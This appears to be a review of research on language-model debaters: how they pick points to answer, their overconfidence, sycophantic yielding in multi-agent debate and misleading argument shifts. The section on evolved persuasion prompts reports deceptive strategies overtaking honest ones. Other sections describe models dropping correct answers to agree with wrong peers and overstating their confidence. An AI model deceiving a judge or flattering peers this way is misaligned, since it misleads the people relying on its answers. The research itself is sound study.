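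The researchers' experiments provide little evidence on whether answering everything is a good policy. Five experienced debate coaches gave three of the system's arguments an average quality score of 4.32 out of 5, compared with 3.65 for three human ones. But these were prepared arguments in favour of a plan, not replies to an opponent. In a second test, the researchers matched human-written opening speeches against the system's speeches in 20 simulated rounds. A judge based on Google's Gemini awarded the system 85 per cent of the rounds. Two other models judged the same transcripts and awarded it 80 and 83 per cent, although 83 per cent of 20 is not a whole number of rounds.

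The Gemini judge often credited the system's line-by-line refutation, which suggests full coverage helped. But it also credited the quality and quantity of the evidence, and the researchers did not test a version that skipped weaker points. Listeners also have to keep track of the arguments by ear, so they may reward coverage less than a model that reads the whole transcript.

### Looking for faulty reasoning

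In *R-Debater*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for mistakes in the opponent's reasoning and uses them to guide its reply. They tested it on Chinese competition debates.

R-Debater finds these mistakes with three prompts. The first turns the opponent's speeches into short formulas, such as Cause(closing streets, fewer customers). The second joins the formulas into a chain of reasoning, and the third makes a model act as a critic and list any contradictions, unsupported assumptions, circular reasoning or overgeneralisations. A separate agent retrieves relevant passages from 1,000 past debates. A language model then uses the list of mistakes and the retrieved passages to write a speech, and a checking agent either accepts it or sends it back with comments.

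The third prompt therefore largely determines which points the system answers, because a point becomes a target if the critic finds something wrong with it. This favours undercutting replies, which Project Debater could seldom make from its prepared texts. But the prompt has no instruction to rank the flaws, so a mistake in a passing remark can get as much attention as one that the whole case depends on.

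An opponent's strongest argument may also contain no mistake. If the council did promise the traders something and closing the streets would break that promise, there is no fallacy to report. The debater would do better to concede the point and argue that other considerations outweigh it, but it could not learn this from a list of flaws.

The system's final check may not catch a debater that switches to a different argument instead of answering its opponent. Li and colleagues formally define a valid turn as one that supports the speaker's side or rebuts the other side, so a speech made up entirely of new arguments for the speaker's own side would qualify. If the checking agent judges relevance the same way, it will accept that speech, though it will catch a debater that drifts to the wrong side.

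In one of the paper's examples, the motion is that society should encourage Generation Z to "rectify" workplace culture. A speaker against the motion says young people's questioning will only cause disorder. The critic calls this a false dichotomy, and R-Debater answers that constructive questioning helps organisations adapt, citing companies that act on employee feedback. The reply is direct and relevant, but "false dichotomy" is a doubtful label, because the speaker predicted a consequence and did not claim there were only two options.

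The paper contrasts this with the output of a simpler retrieval system, which it faults for not engaging with the opponent's reasoning. But the simpler system was arguing against the motion, as was the speaker it supposedly failed to rebut, so the comparison is unfair.

The wider evaluation, which used GPT-4o on 32 debates, is more informative. R-Debater scored 0.822 on an automated measure of argument quality. Agent4Debate, an earlier system that divides the work among a searcher, an analyser, a writer and a reviewer, scored 0.783. Twenty members of a university debating association also compared speeches from four systems. They preferred R-Debater's 76 per cent of the time and Agent4Debate's 16 per cent, though the exact percentages could come from as few as 38 choices in total.

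Using a smaller model, Li and colleagues then removed the agent that finds flaws, and the overall score fell from 0.831 to 0.761. They emphasise the drop in the logic score, from 0.954 to 0.875, but the score for persuasiveness and style fell further, from 0.841 to 0.735, so the agent seems to improve the speeches generally. Removing the labels for types of argument lowered the overall score much more, to 0.528.

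None of this shows that R-Debater picks the right points to answer. The automated measure covers style, logic and factual support, and a speech can score well on all three while ignoring the opponent's main point.

### Planning several replies ahead

TreeDebater, the system in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*, treats the choice of points as a planning problem. In its opening and rebuttal speeches, it can propose a new claim, reinforce an earlier one, attack the opponent's claims or answer an attack on one of its own claims.

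Before the debate, TreeDebater proposes several claims for its side. A language model writes counterarguments to each claim, then answers those counterarguments, and so on. TreeDebater does the same for claims the opponent might make. The results are called rehearsal trees.

The system then scores every argument in the trees. A reply to a counterargument gets an immediate score, f₀, which is the average of two ratings: how strongly it attacks the counterargument and how strongly it supports the original claim. TreeDebater also considers what the opponent could say next:

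**fₖ(argument) = f₀(argument) − γ × (highest fₖ₋₁ among its counterarguments)**

Here k is the number of further steps the system considers. The factor γ gives later steps less weight because the opponent may not respond. The formula assumes that an opponent who does respond will choose the most damaging counterargument.

The table applies this to two replies to the argument that shops will lose customers. The scores are invented, and γ is 0.5.

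| Reply | Immediate score | Score of best counterargument | Score one step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops will gain customers, because people stay longer in streets without traffic | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| People drive because they can park at the door, which does not mean they would refuse to walk | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.50 |

The system prefers the second reply because it claims less and is harder to attack. The first looks stronger before the system considers possible rebuttals, but the opponent could answer it by naming a town where sales fell after the streets closed.

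The system sets k according to how many rounds remain, excluding closing speeches, so the side giving the last rebuttal uses k = 0 and considers only the immediate scores. It would rank the first reply higher because the opponent has no rebuttal left in which to expose the weakness. This is good tactics, but it means the system favors a vulnerable claim most when nobody can properly test it.

The ratings come from two small language models. The researchers trained them on arguments from the debate website Kialo, using human judgements of whether each argument had a high, medium or low impact on the one it addressed. The model for attacks predicted the right category 72 per cent of the time, and the model for support 67 per cent. The ratings are a useful guide to which replies people find effective, but they are far from reliable, and each further step the system looks ahead adds more ratings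 that could be wrong.

During the debate, TreeDebater keeps a running record of claims and attacks, including how often the speakers have returned to each claim. It uses this record to list possible actions, and adds any prepared arguments from the rehearsal trees along with their scores. A language model then makes the final choice. It receives a list of the areas of dispute, each rated high, medium or low in importance, with instructions to divide about 520 words among them and explicit permission to ignore less important points.

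The researchers suggest judging a claim's importance by how many times speakers have returned to it. This works for arguments that both sides keep contesting, but it could lead the system to overlook a dropped argument. If the opponent mentions the promise to the traders once and TreeDebater does not answer, the count stays low and the point looks unimportant, even though a judge under the strict American convention would treat it as established.

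To test the system, the researchers gave TreeDebater and Agent4Debate the same partial debate and had each produce the next speech. American participants recruited online listened to both versions and chose the better one. The table combines the results for the two sides of the motion.

| Speech | Underlying model | TreeDebater won | Tied | TreeDebater lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 | 4 | 7 |
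| Rebuttal | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Closing | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| Opening | DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Rebuttal | DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| Closing | DeepSeek-V3 | 9 | 9 | 4 |

TreeDebater won more comparisons overall, but its results on rebuttals, where choosing targets matters most, depended on the model. It did well with DeepSeek and lost slightly more often than it won with Gemini. Its advantage in closing speeches may be partly due to keeping within the time limit. The researchers cut off speeches that ran over, and in a separate check only 13.5 per cent of Agent4Debate's closing speeches with Gemini, and 5.8 per cent with DeepSeek, were within the limit.

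In full debates, more votes shifted towards TreeDebater's side than towards Agent4Debate's, by 46 per cent to 13 with Gemini and 40 per cent to 30 with DeepSeek. But listeners in the DeepSeek debates rated TreeDebater's rebuttals slightly lower, at 3.71 out of 5 compared with 3.81 for Agent4Debate's. The debates covered only four motions with Gemini and seven with DeepSeek.

In rebuttals, Agent4Debate concentrated on attacking and answering the opponent's latest speech, while TreeDebater more often returned to its own earlier claims, as human experts do. According to the researchers, experts remind the audience of their case and shift the debate to issues that favor them, rather than trying to answer every point. TreeDebater's actions became less varied when the researchers removed the running record of the debate.

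That ablation shows that the record affects what the system chooses to do, but not that the choices are better. The researchers compared only the types of action, not how persuasive listeners found each version. One listener's comment is weak evidence that more rebuttal is not always better. The listener rated a losing TreeDebater rebuttal 2 out of 5 and complained that it was "Picking apart every detail of the other side's argument."

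### Points that models tend to miss

More than half of TreeDebater's possible actions matched something in its rehearsal trees. The rate may be this high because the opposing system ran on the same underlying model and so produced the same objections.

In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that even models from different companies make very similar arguments. They collected short essays from 195 New York Times debates, in each of which several people had answered the same question. They then had five language models write essays on those questions, and compared the main arguments within each group for each debate. Among human writers, 65.3 per cent of main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 per cent among the models.

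One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop anxiously pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers made a similar argument. Other human writers argued, for example, that standards of hygiene differ between cultures, or that purification rituals are mainly a search for the sacred.

The models' essays became more varied when the researchers asked for a diverse set, but a typical model still produced only about half of the distinct human arguments. Together, the five models produced 98.1 per cent of the arguments that several people had made and 67.8 per cent of those that only one person had made. Among essays with the same main argument, 41.0 per cent of the human writers' supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1 per cent of the models'. The models' points tended to be general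 and hedged, while people more often used concrete points specific to the topic.

The writers of these essays had no opponent's speech to answer, so they could not drop an argument in the debating sense. A model might respond well to an unusual point once someone raises it. The study is therefore better evidence about how models prepare for a debate than about how they answer an opponent. A model generating objections to closing a city centre will almost certainly include lost trade but may well omit the promise to the traders. TreeDebater's rehearsal trees would thus probably predict a human opponent's arguments less well than they predicted another model's.

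Better prediction would not make models' replies in a debate less general. Kim and colleagues found that models often moved directly from supporting an argument to proposing what to do. This step made up 29.4 per cent of transitions in the models' essays and 12.3 per cent in the human ones. A debater with the same habit might give a vague answer about the traders and then propose new market stalls, without discussing whether the promise was binding.

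They also report that human-preference evaluators favoured both common arguments and model-written essays. Training a debater to satisfy such evaluators could narrow its choice of points even further.

### Asking for something new or for a direct clash

A designer can also change which points the model answers by changing its instructions. Lai tried this in a smaller experiment with 10 motions, in English and Chinese, generating each debate three times.

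Under one prompt, the model had to review everything said so far, avoid restating any of it, and introduce at least one new argument, example, mechanism, effect or trade-off. Under another, it had to find the most important unresolved disagreement and move the debate forward on that point.

In the city centre debate, the novelty prompt could lead a speaker to bring up ambulances while the dispute over shops remains open. The clash prompt should lead the speaker to return to that dispute, but it also required a reason, example or other consideration that no speaker had raised before. The experiment therefore compares new points on any topic with new points on the main disagreement, so it cannot isolate the effect of asking for a direct answer.

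Lai compared the prompts by measuring how similar each argument was to the closest earlier argument in the debate. On the main measure, the novelty prompt lowered average similarity by 0.029 in English and 0.027 in Chinese, and the clash prompt also lowered it in both languages. This is unsurprising because both prompts asked for new material.

Lower similarity does not necessarily mean a better choice of points. A direct rebuttal often repeats much of the claim it answers, so the measure can count it as repetition. Lai took 200 pairs of arguments from the most similar tenth and had a model label the later argument in each pair. It labelled 35 per cent as rebuttals or responses, 36.5 per cent as refinements or extensions and 28.5 per cent as redundant restatements. A prompt that reduces similarity could therefore remove useful rebuttals along with the repetition.

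Lai did not have the debates from these two prompts judged for quality. A separate comparison did include quality, but it used a milder instruction to add something new and extend earlier points rather than restate them. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave debates on 71 motions scores from 1 to 10, without being told which prompt had produced them. The table shows the changes from the basic prompt.

| Quality | English | Chinese |
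|---|---|---|
| Development of the arguments | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Engagement with the other side and unresolved points | +0.70 | +0.10 |
| Strength of the final arguments | +0.76 | +0.27 |

Engagement with the opponent rose in English, and the small change in Chinese was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This suggests that new material did not simply displace answers to the opponent, possibly because the milder instruction was added to the basic prompt, which still included the instruction to respond to the previous speaker. A direct rebuttal can also include a new example or mechanism, such as evidence that shops in a similar town gained trade.

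The speeches also became about 24 per cent longer in English and 30 per cent longer in Chinese, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra length. Because a single model did the scoring, it is uncertain whether people would notice the same difference.

### Tactics that evolve when winning is the goal

A designer can reward a debater for winning, rather than tell it which points to answer, and see which strategies do best. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) did this in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* by evolving prompts while leaving the model unchanged.

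In each debate, two copies of a model read a story and defended different answers to a question about it. A judge, also a language model, saw only the debate and had to pick the right answer. The researchers started with 35 strategy prompts in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. After each tournament, they removed the weaker half of each family and had a model write new variants of the survivors. They repeated this for 20 generations.

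Strategies earned rating points under two goals. Under the persuasion goal, a strategy gained points by beating other strategies, regardless of which answer was true. Under the truth goal, pairs of strategies gained points together when the judge chose the correct answer.

In an example run under the persuasion goal, with a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 questions, the rational strategies improved fastest, and their average rating passed 750 by generation 16. The researchers kept one family of strategies inept as a control, and its average stayed below 300. A 450-point lead on this rating scale corresponds to an expected win rate of about 93 per cent. But deceptive strategies overtook the rational ones in the last two generations.

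The researchers included deception as a family of prompts from the start, so the system did not discover it for itself. Selection also took place within each family, so deceptive prompts were guaranteed to survive even when they were losing. They do seem to have improved enough during the run to beat honest-sounding argument, but their lead appeared only at the end of a single example and might not have lasted or recurred.

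Other results were more favourable to persuasion as a goal. In an experiment with 10 questions, strategies with higher ratings tended to produce more accurate judgements on new questions (correlation 0.892). The deliberately inept prompts probably account for some of this, since they would do badly on both measures. Across different models and numbers of questions, persuasion-trained strategies also lost up to 13.94 percentage points less accuracy than truth-trained ones between the training questions and new ones.

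A rating based on wins cannot show how a debater responds to its opponent's points. A deceptive debater might ignore a damaging quotation from the story and change the subject, or it might answer with an invented passage that seems to contradict the quotation, which the judge could not check against the story.

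## Whether language-model debaters know when their case is weak

To respond sensibly, a debater needs to estimate what its opponent meant, whether its own reply is sound, and whether it is winning. It can be right about one of these and wrong about the others. Suppose a debater argues for closing the city centre, its opponent says that shops will lose customers, and the debater answers that trade rose in a similar town. The debater has understood the claim, but its reply is weaker than it sounds if that town also opened a railway station in the same year. The debater may still be winning if the judge does not know about the station.

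A debater that recognised its case was weak could concede the point, look for a better reply or move to another argument. Language models readily rate the strength of their case numerically, but usually rate it too high.

### Confidence of winning

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged 60 debates on six policy motions between ten models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both sides wrote their opening speeches without seeing each other's, then wrote a rebuttal and a final speech with access to the speeches from earlier rounds. After every speech, each model privately bet from 0 to 100 to represent its chance of winning and explained why.

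The researchers also had each model debate a copy of itself. In one version, they told the model only that its opponent was an identical copy. In another, they added that its chance of winning was therefore exactly 50 per cent.

| Opponent | Average bet after opening | After rebuttal | After final speech | Debates where both final bets exceeded 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
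| A copy | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| A copy, with the odds stated as even | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 0% |

Each debate has exactly one winner, so the two debaters' chances of winning must add up to 100 per cent. Their bets, which are estimates of those chances, might reasonably add up to more in a single debate, because each debater bets before reading the other's latest speech. But half of all debaters win, so the bets of well-calibrated debaters would average 50 over many debates. In the 60 debates between different models, the final bets averaged 83.3, which is 33 points too high, and both debaters' final bets were above 50 in every debate.

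An advantage for one side would not explain this overconfidence. Panels of AI judges awarded 71.7 per cent of the debates to the side opposing the motion, but a debater that foresaw this should have bet about 72 when opposing and 28 when proposing, which averages 50. Prasad and Nguyen do not rely on these verdicts, because the judges were unanimous in only 38.3 per cent of debates.

The steady rise is a separate error. A well-calibrated debater changes its estimate as it reads new speeches, but those changes should average out to zero, because a debater that expects its estimate to rise should already have raised it. The models that were told the odds were even started at the right figure, but their estimates still rose by seven points.

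Against other models, Gemini 2.0 Flash's confidence stayed at around 64 or 65 throughout, while that of Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 67.5 to 88.3. People are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite an earlier study in which American college debaters put their chances of winning at 65 per cent on average. But the students' estimates had a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with about 8 for the models' opening bets, so the students seem to have distinguished more between promising and unpromising debates.

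The betting rules may have inflated the numbers. As the researchers described the rules to another model, a winner received the amount it had bet plus the amount its opponent had bet, and a loser forfeited its own bet. For a debater with probability p of winning, a bet of b and an opponent's bet of o, the expected return is:

**p(b + o) − (1 − p)b = (2p − 1)b + po**

This grows with b whenever p is above 0.5, so a debater that is only 55 per cent sure should bet 100. One model reasoned in roughly this way and decided to bet the maximum. But such cases seem to have been uncommon. The checking model compared each bet with the debater's private reasoning and found overbetting in 3.1 per cent of cases between different models and 11.6 per cent in the ordinary debates between copies of the same model. The incentive therefore explains little of the overconfidence, unless it also inflated the confidence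 expressed in the private reasoning.

The starting level of confidence is less certain than the rise. In a four-round version with five of the models, opening bets averaged only 49.7, though confidence again rose by about nine points before the end. Prasad and Nguyen attribute the low start to the choice of models, but the same five had opened at an average of about 73 against other models and 59 against copies of themselves, so something else in the set-up must have mattered.

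### What overconfidence does to a rule for conceding

Suppose a designer tells the debater in the city centre debate to stop claiming that shops will gain customers, and to admit that they will lose them, once its chance of winning falls below 40 per cent. If its real chance is 30 per cent and it overestimates by 33 points, it will report 63 per cent and keep making the claim. With the same error, it will concede the point only when its real chance is below 7 per cent. Its estimate also tends to rise with every speech, so the rule becomes less likely to take effect as the opponent gets more chances to expose the weakness in its case.

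Subtracting 33 points from every estimate would help only if the debater's estimates were lower in the debates it was losing. Prasad and Nguyen could not establish whether this was the case because they lacked reliable verdicts.

Overconfidence does less harm to a rule that compares responses. If the debater predicts an 85 per cent chance of winning by defending its claim about the shops and 88 per cent by conceding it and arguing that other points outweigh it, it will concede. It would make the same choice if both figures were 33 points too high, because equal errors don't change which is higher. The rule can favour the wrong response if the debater overrates its existing claims more than the alternatives. Overconfidence can also encourage a debater to switch arguments, since it has little reason to spend time on a difficult objection when it predicts that it is far ahead.

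Prasad and Nguyen reduced the rise in confidence by asking models that were debating copies of themselves to consider why the opponent could win as well as why they would. Average confidence went from 67.0 to 70.1, a rise of three points instead of eleven, but the opening estimate was still too high. Telling the models that the odds were even corrected that estimate, but in an ordinary debate nobody can give them the correct odds.

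A debater's estimate of its chances of winning, even if perfect, would be a poor guide to when honesty requires it to concede. If its false claim has fooled the judge, the debater could correctly put its chances at 90 per cent. To decide whether to withdraw the claim, it needs to know whether the claim is sound.

### Defending a side the model would not choose

One possible sign of a weak case is that the model would have chosen the other side. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, measured this for o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They collected 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time and needs to pass.

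The researchers asked each model each question five times and recorded its most common answer. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model's answer changed, leaving 145 questions. They treat the stable answer as the model's prior belief. This is a modest test, as they acknowledge, because a habit acquired in training would also produce consistent answers.

The researchers next told the models that they would have to persuade a judge, and let them choose a side. If the description of the judge suggested an outlook contrary to a model's prior belief, the model often chose the judge's side. Without a description, the models rarely changed their earlier answers. They therefore chose according to what they expected the judge to accept. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, did not have the described outlook and was instructed to be objective.

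In the debates, each model gave three speeches of about 200 words. The researchers measured persuasiveness using Elo ratings, which convert wins and losses into a score, as in chess. All four models had higher ratings when defending the side that matched their prior belief.

This looks like evidence that models argue less convincingly for positions they would reject, but the judge's own preferences could also explain it. When both debaters wrote their speeches simultaneously, the judge chose the same answer to a given question in an average of 84.5 per cent of trials, regardless of which model defended it. One question was whether a personal trainer should claim to have more certifications than they do. A judge is likely to favour "no" before reading either speech, and the models would probably say "no" too. A model assigned "yes" is then defending an answer that it rejects and that is also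 harder to win with. Having every model argue both sides makes the comparison between models fair, but it does not separate these two disadvantages.

Arguments against a model's own belief, however, received better quality ratings. Carro and colleagues gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments that a single model had written on the same question, one for its prior belief and one against. GPT-5-chat more often chose the argument against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Those arguments were also slightly more likely to attack the opponent. The researchers suggest that lying may demand more elaborate arguments, as it often does in people, but they doubt how well the comparison applies to AI. Another possibility is that unpopular answers take more work to defend. Either way, a judge cannot assume that a clear, well-supported speech comes from a debater that would endorse its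 conclusion.

The instructions gave the models no way to act on a conflict between their assigned side and their belief. They forbade a debater to "concede or abandon" its stance, which a cautious model could interpret as a ban on conceding even a single point. A model defending the closure of the city centre might then not admit that shops will lose trade, even if it believes they will. A designer could ask for the model's own answer before assigning a side, and explicitly permit more concessions when that answer conflicts with the assigned side.

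### Giving up a correct answer

Debaters that are free to change their answers can fail in the opposite way. In multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and reasons, and revise their own. Nobody assigns them sides, and the aim is to reach the right answer.

Suppose two models debate whether closing a town's centre reduced its shops' takings. The first correctly answers that it did not, and the second points out that takings fell in December. Storms caused the fall, but the first model cannot explain it and changes its answer, treating its failure to find a reply as proof that the objection was right. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) describes a related failure, sycophancy between debaters, in which a model abandons a correct answer to agree with other models that are wrong.

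Debaters are often right to change their answer. *CRAwDAD* (2025), which had pairs of models debate questions about cause and effect, found 577 cases in which the first speaker gave a wrong answer with more than 90 per cent confidence and the debate corrected it. A ban on conceding the answer would have left all 577 answers wrong.

Whether this freedom helps overall depends on how many answers the models get right to begin with. Let a be the share of correct initial answers, c the share of those that the models give up, and w the share of wrong answers that they correct. Debate improves accuracy only if:

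**w > ac / (1 − a)**

If models give up 10 per cent of their correct answers, those that start at 50 per cent accuracy must correct more than 10 per cent of their errors to improve overall. Those that start at 70 per cent must correct more than 23 per cent, and those that start at 90 per cent must correct more than 90 per cent. The same willingness to yield therefore does more damage to models that are usually right.

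*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that models were most likely to change a correct answer to an incorrect one when no other participant had initially agreed with them. On one set of school mathematics problems, the strongest and weakest of the three models were both far less likely to make this mistake than the one in between, so general ability does not predict it well. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites related work in which a single correct dissenter sharply reduced yielding. A debater in a two-model debate never has such an ally, although one opponent may exert less pressure than a unanimous group.

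A model may change its answer for different reasons, which *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) separates by asking models to reconsider under three conditions: with no information about the other debaters, with only their answers, and with their answers and reasoning. In an invented example, a model gives up 4 of 100 correct answers when merely asked to think again, 10 when it sees that others disagree, and 18 when it also reads their reasoning. Four of the changes would reflect ordinary instability, six more the disagreement itself, and another eight the arguments. Only the last eight would suggest that the model yielded because it had no good reply.

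*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) argues that training on human preferences discourages models from disagreeing and so causes much of this yielding. It reports that copies of a model did better correcting their own answers in isolation than debating without guidance. It also finds that different models fail for different reasons, so a single instruction such as "do not give in to pressure" may not suit them all.

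The two kinds of debater differ mainly in what their instructions reward and what they may give up.

| | Assigned a side | Free to change its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Win for that side | Reach the correct answer |
| What it may concede | Individual points, if the instructions allow it | Individual points or the whole answer |
| Likely failure | Defending a false claim to the end | Giving up a true one |
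| Confidence during the debate | Rises on average, in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment | Rises after a change of answer and does not fall after a defence, in *CRAwDAD* |

The last row helps explain how language models can be both overconfident and easily swayed. In *CRAwDAD*, models that were persuaded by their opponent were usually considerably more confident in their new answer than they had been in their old one. High confidence may therefore not mean that a model will hold its position. These experiments used different models and tasks, so they cannot isolate the effect of allowing a model to concede. A cleaner test would give the same model the same question and challenge, and vary only whether it had to keep its side.

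### Whether stated confidence guides the reply

A confidence score is useful for choosing a reply only if it is lower when the reply is worse. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found that this relationship was weak. After the second round of debate, the models' confidence had a correlation of only 0.10 with their correctness, compared with 0.69 with their own first-round confidence. Answers with confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 62.9 per cent of the time, and those with confidence of 0.9 or more were right about 58 per cent of the time. A debater that conceded only when its confidence was low would therefore have kept some of its worst answers.

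A model's stated confidence can be particularly uninformative on hard questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) audited five models and found that their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. It was also 25 to 60 points above the probability the models assigned to their answers when generating them, a second measure of confidence that a program can read from the output without asking for a self-assessment. The largest failures occurred when the probabilities showed real uncertainty but the model still stated high confidence.

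Debaters cannot reliably tell whose case is weaker by exchanging confidence scores. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) found that when two models disagreed, their raw scores often failed to show which one knew better. The scores may still affect the outcome. In *CRAwDAD*, models were more easily persuaded by more confident arguments, though these may also have been better. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) assumes that models that can see confidence scores will not necessarily use them well, so its training rewards models both for stating calibrated scores and for using other models' scores to reach correct answers.

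The strongest evidence that confidence influences what a model does comes from outside debate. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers. They first measured the probability each model assigned to its answer, then repeated the questions with an option to decline. GPT-4o answered 63.7 per cent correctly when it had to choose. When it could decline, it declined 56.6 per cent of the questions and got 69.1 per cent of the rest right. Its earlier confidence was a far better predictor of which questions it would decline than their difficulty was. The model had not been given a confidence threshold, but it behaved as if it had one, and was about equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of 77 per cent.

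To test whether confidence caused the decision to answer or decline, the researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activity over 25 questions on which it was confident and 25 on which it was not, and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this difference while the model processed a new question should raise its confidence, and subtracting the difference should lower it. The model declined 66.5 per cent of questions with the largest subtraction and only 7.0 per cent with the largest addition. Accuracy on the questions it did answer fell only from 59.2 to 53.7 per cent, so the change affected its willingness to answer much more than its ability.

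This is good evidence that an internal signal helps control the decision. But the researchers defined confident questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for declining, so the pattern they added may have included some of the model's inclination to decline as well as its confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues also asked the models separately to state their confidence in their answers on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In all four models they analysed, this rating helped to predict which questions the model would decline, even after they took the probabilities into account. But it was worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the researchers did not manipulate it directly. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports Miao and Ungar's finding that models represent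 their stated confidence separately from the internal signal that tracks whether they are right. A model could therefore use its stated confidence to decide what to do and still decide badly.

Declining a quiz question is also much simpler than conceding in a debate, where the debater must find something else to say and may lose by admitting the point. To test directly whether confidence guides a debater's choice, researchers could pause a debate after an objection about lost trade, change the model's internal confidence in a rebuttal, and have it choose between that rebuttal, a concession and a new argument. If confidence guides the choice, lowering it should make the model choose the rebuttal less often.

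Such a test would need carefully worded instructions. Kumaran and colleagues also told models to decline whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold. The wording that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma, which declined fewer than 5 per cent of questions until the threshold reached 80 per cent. Of the 20 paraphrases they tried, 13 made Gemma decline more than 80 per cent of questions at a threshold of 100 per cent. A debater that never concedes may therefore be overconfident, or it may only need a differently worded instruction.

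## When a change of argument misleads the audience

If an AI debater is arguing for closing a city centre to cars and its opponent says that shops would lose trade, the debater may rate its rebuttal as weak and argue instead that the closure would let ambulances through faster. Changing the argument may be its best move, but whether it misleads the audience depends on what they then believe about the effect on shops.

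### What listeners expect from a reply

Listeners normally assume that a reply is relevant to what came before it. The philosopher Paul Grice listed relevance among four norms that people follow when they cooperate in conversation. Rogers and Norton (2011) point out in *The Artful Dodger* that listeners who assume relevance may not notice an irrelevant answer if it is close enough to the question.

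A debater can therefore mislead people without saying anything false. Ambulances may well get through faster, but a listener may still think the debater has answered the argument about the shops. The risk depends on how the debater introduces the new argument.

| Move | Example | What the audience may wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| Announced shift | "I have no answer on the shops today, so I will turn to ambulances." | Very little |
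| Silent shift | "Closing the centre will also let ambulances through faster." | The point about the shops was minor, or someone has dealt with it |
| Shift presented as an answer | "My opponent worries about the shops. My answer is that ambulances will get through faster." | The debater has answered the point |
| Reply to a claim the opponent never made | "My opponent says nobody will ever shop here again. Of course people will." | The opponent made that claim, and the debater has refuted it |

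An announced shift is honest even when the objection is decisive, because the audience knows that the objection still stands. A silent shift is harder to assess. An experienced debate judge takes notes and knows that nobody has time to answer everything, so the judge takes silence to mean that the point is unanswered. A first-time listener may have no notes and may have forgotten the objection by the end of the speech.

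Presenting a change of argument as an answer is more misleading than simply changing the argument, because the system falsely claims to have addressed the opponent's point. Replying to a claim the opponent never made can be even more misleading, because it sounds like a direct rebuttal but leaves the real point unanswered and misinforms the audience about what the opponent said.

### Red herrings and straw men

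Argumentation theorists call the last two errors the red herring and the straw man. A red herring is an argument that draws attention away from the issue, and a straw man is a distorted version of an opponent's position that is easier to attack.

Whether an argument is a red herring depends on the issue it is meant to address. The philosopher Douglas Walton judged relevance by whether an argument could form part of a chain of reasoning leading to the question the speakers are trying to settle. The argument that ambulances would be faster is relevant to the motion because it is a reason to close the streets. But it is not a reason to think that shops will keep their customers, so it is a red herring if the debater offers it as an answer on that point. A remark about the opponent's expensive car would be irrelevant to both issues.

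Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who founded the pragma-dialectical school of argumentation theory, proposed rules for an ideal discussion in which two people try to resolve a disagreement on its merits. They treated any breach of these rules as a fallacy. One rule requires speakers to defend a position only with arguments relevant to it. Another requires them to attack only the position the other side actually put forward, which rules out straw men. An automated debater can break either rule by accident, because a breach depends on the argument made and not on the speaker's motives.

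The ideal discussion also requires people to withdraw a position they have failed to defend. A debater with an assigned side cannot do that, so competitive debate falls short of the ideal by design. The rules are still useful for assessing a single reply.

Walton identifies a straw man by comparing the attack with what the opponent has said or is otherwise committed to. Claim matching is meant to make the same comparison, so a false match can produce a straw man. For example, a system might mistake a defence of the right to abstain for the claim that compulsory voting is undemocratic.

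Raising the confidence threshold makes the system less likely to answer a claim that the opponent never made, but more likely to change the argument without acknowledging a point that the opponent did make. If the scores are well calibrated and the threshold is 0.75, about one in four replies just above the threshold answers a claim that nobody made. Just below the threshold, the opponent did make about three in four of the points that the system skips.

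### How often people notice a different question

Rogers and Norton tested whether people notice when a speaker answers the wrong question. In their first study, 333 people watched a four-minute video of a mock political debate. One speaker was asked about either universal health care or illegal drug use, and gave the same recorded answer about health care in both versions. Viewers then picked the original question from four options, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

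When 48 other people read the answer and chose the question it fitted best, 94 per cent chose health care, so the answer itself was not ambiguous. According to an article in The Jury Expert about the same research, it began "I'm glad you asked me that". The experiments therefore tested a shift presented as an answer, which should be harder to notice than one the speaker announces.

The researchers ran three more studies with the same answer. The table shows how many people identified the original question.

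| Condition | Question on health care | Question on drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, no special instruction | 88% | 39% |
| Study 1, told to consider whether they liked the speakers | 78% | 25% |
| Study 2, audio only | 82% | 54% |
| Study 3, video | 84% | 67% |
| Study 4, question not on screen during the answer | 85% | 39% |
| Study 4, question on screen during the answer | 95% | 88% |

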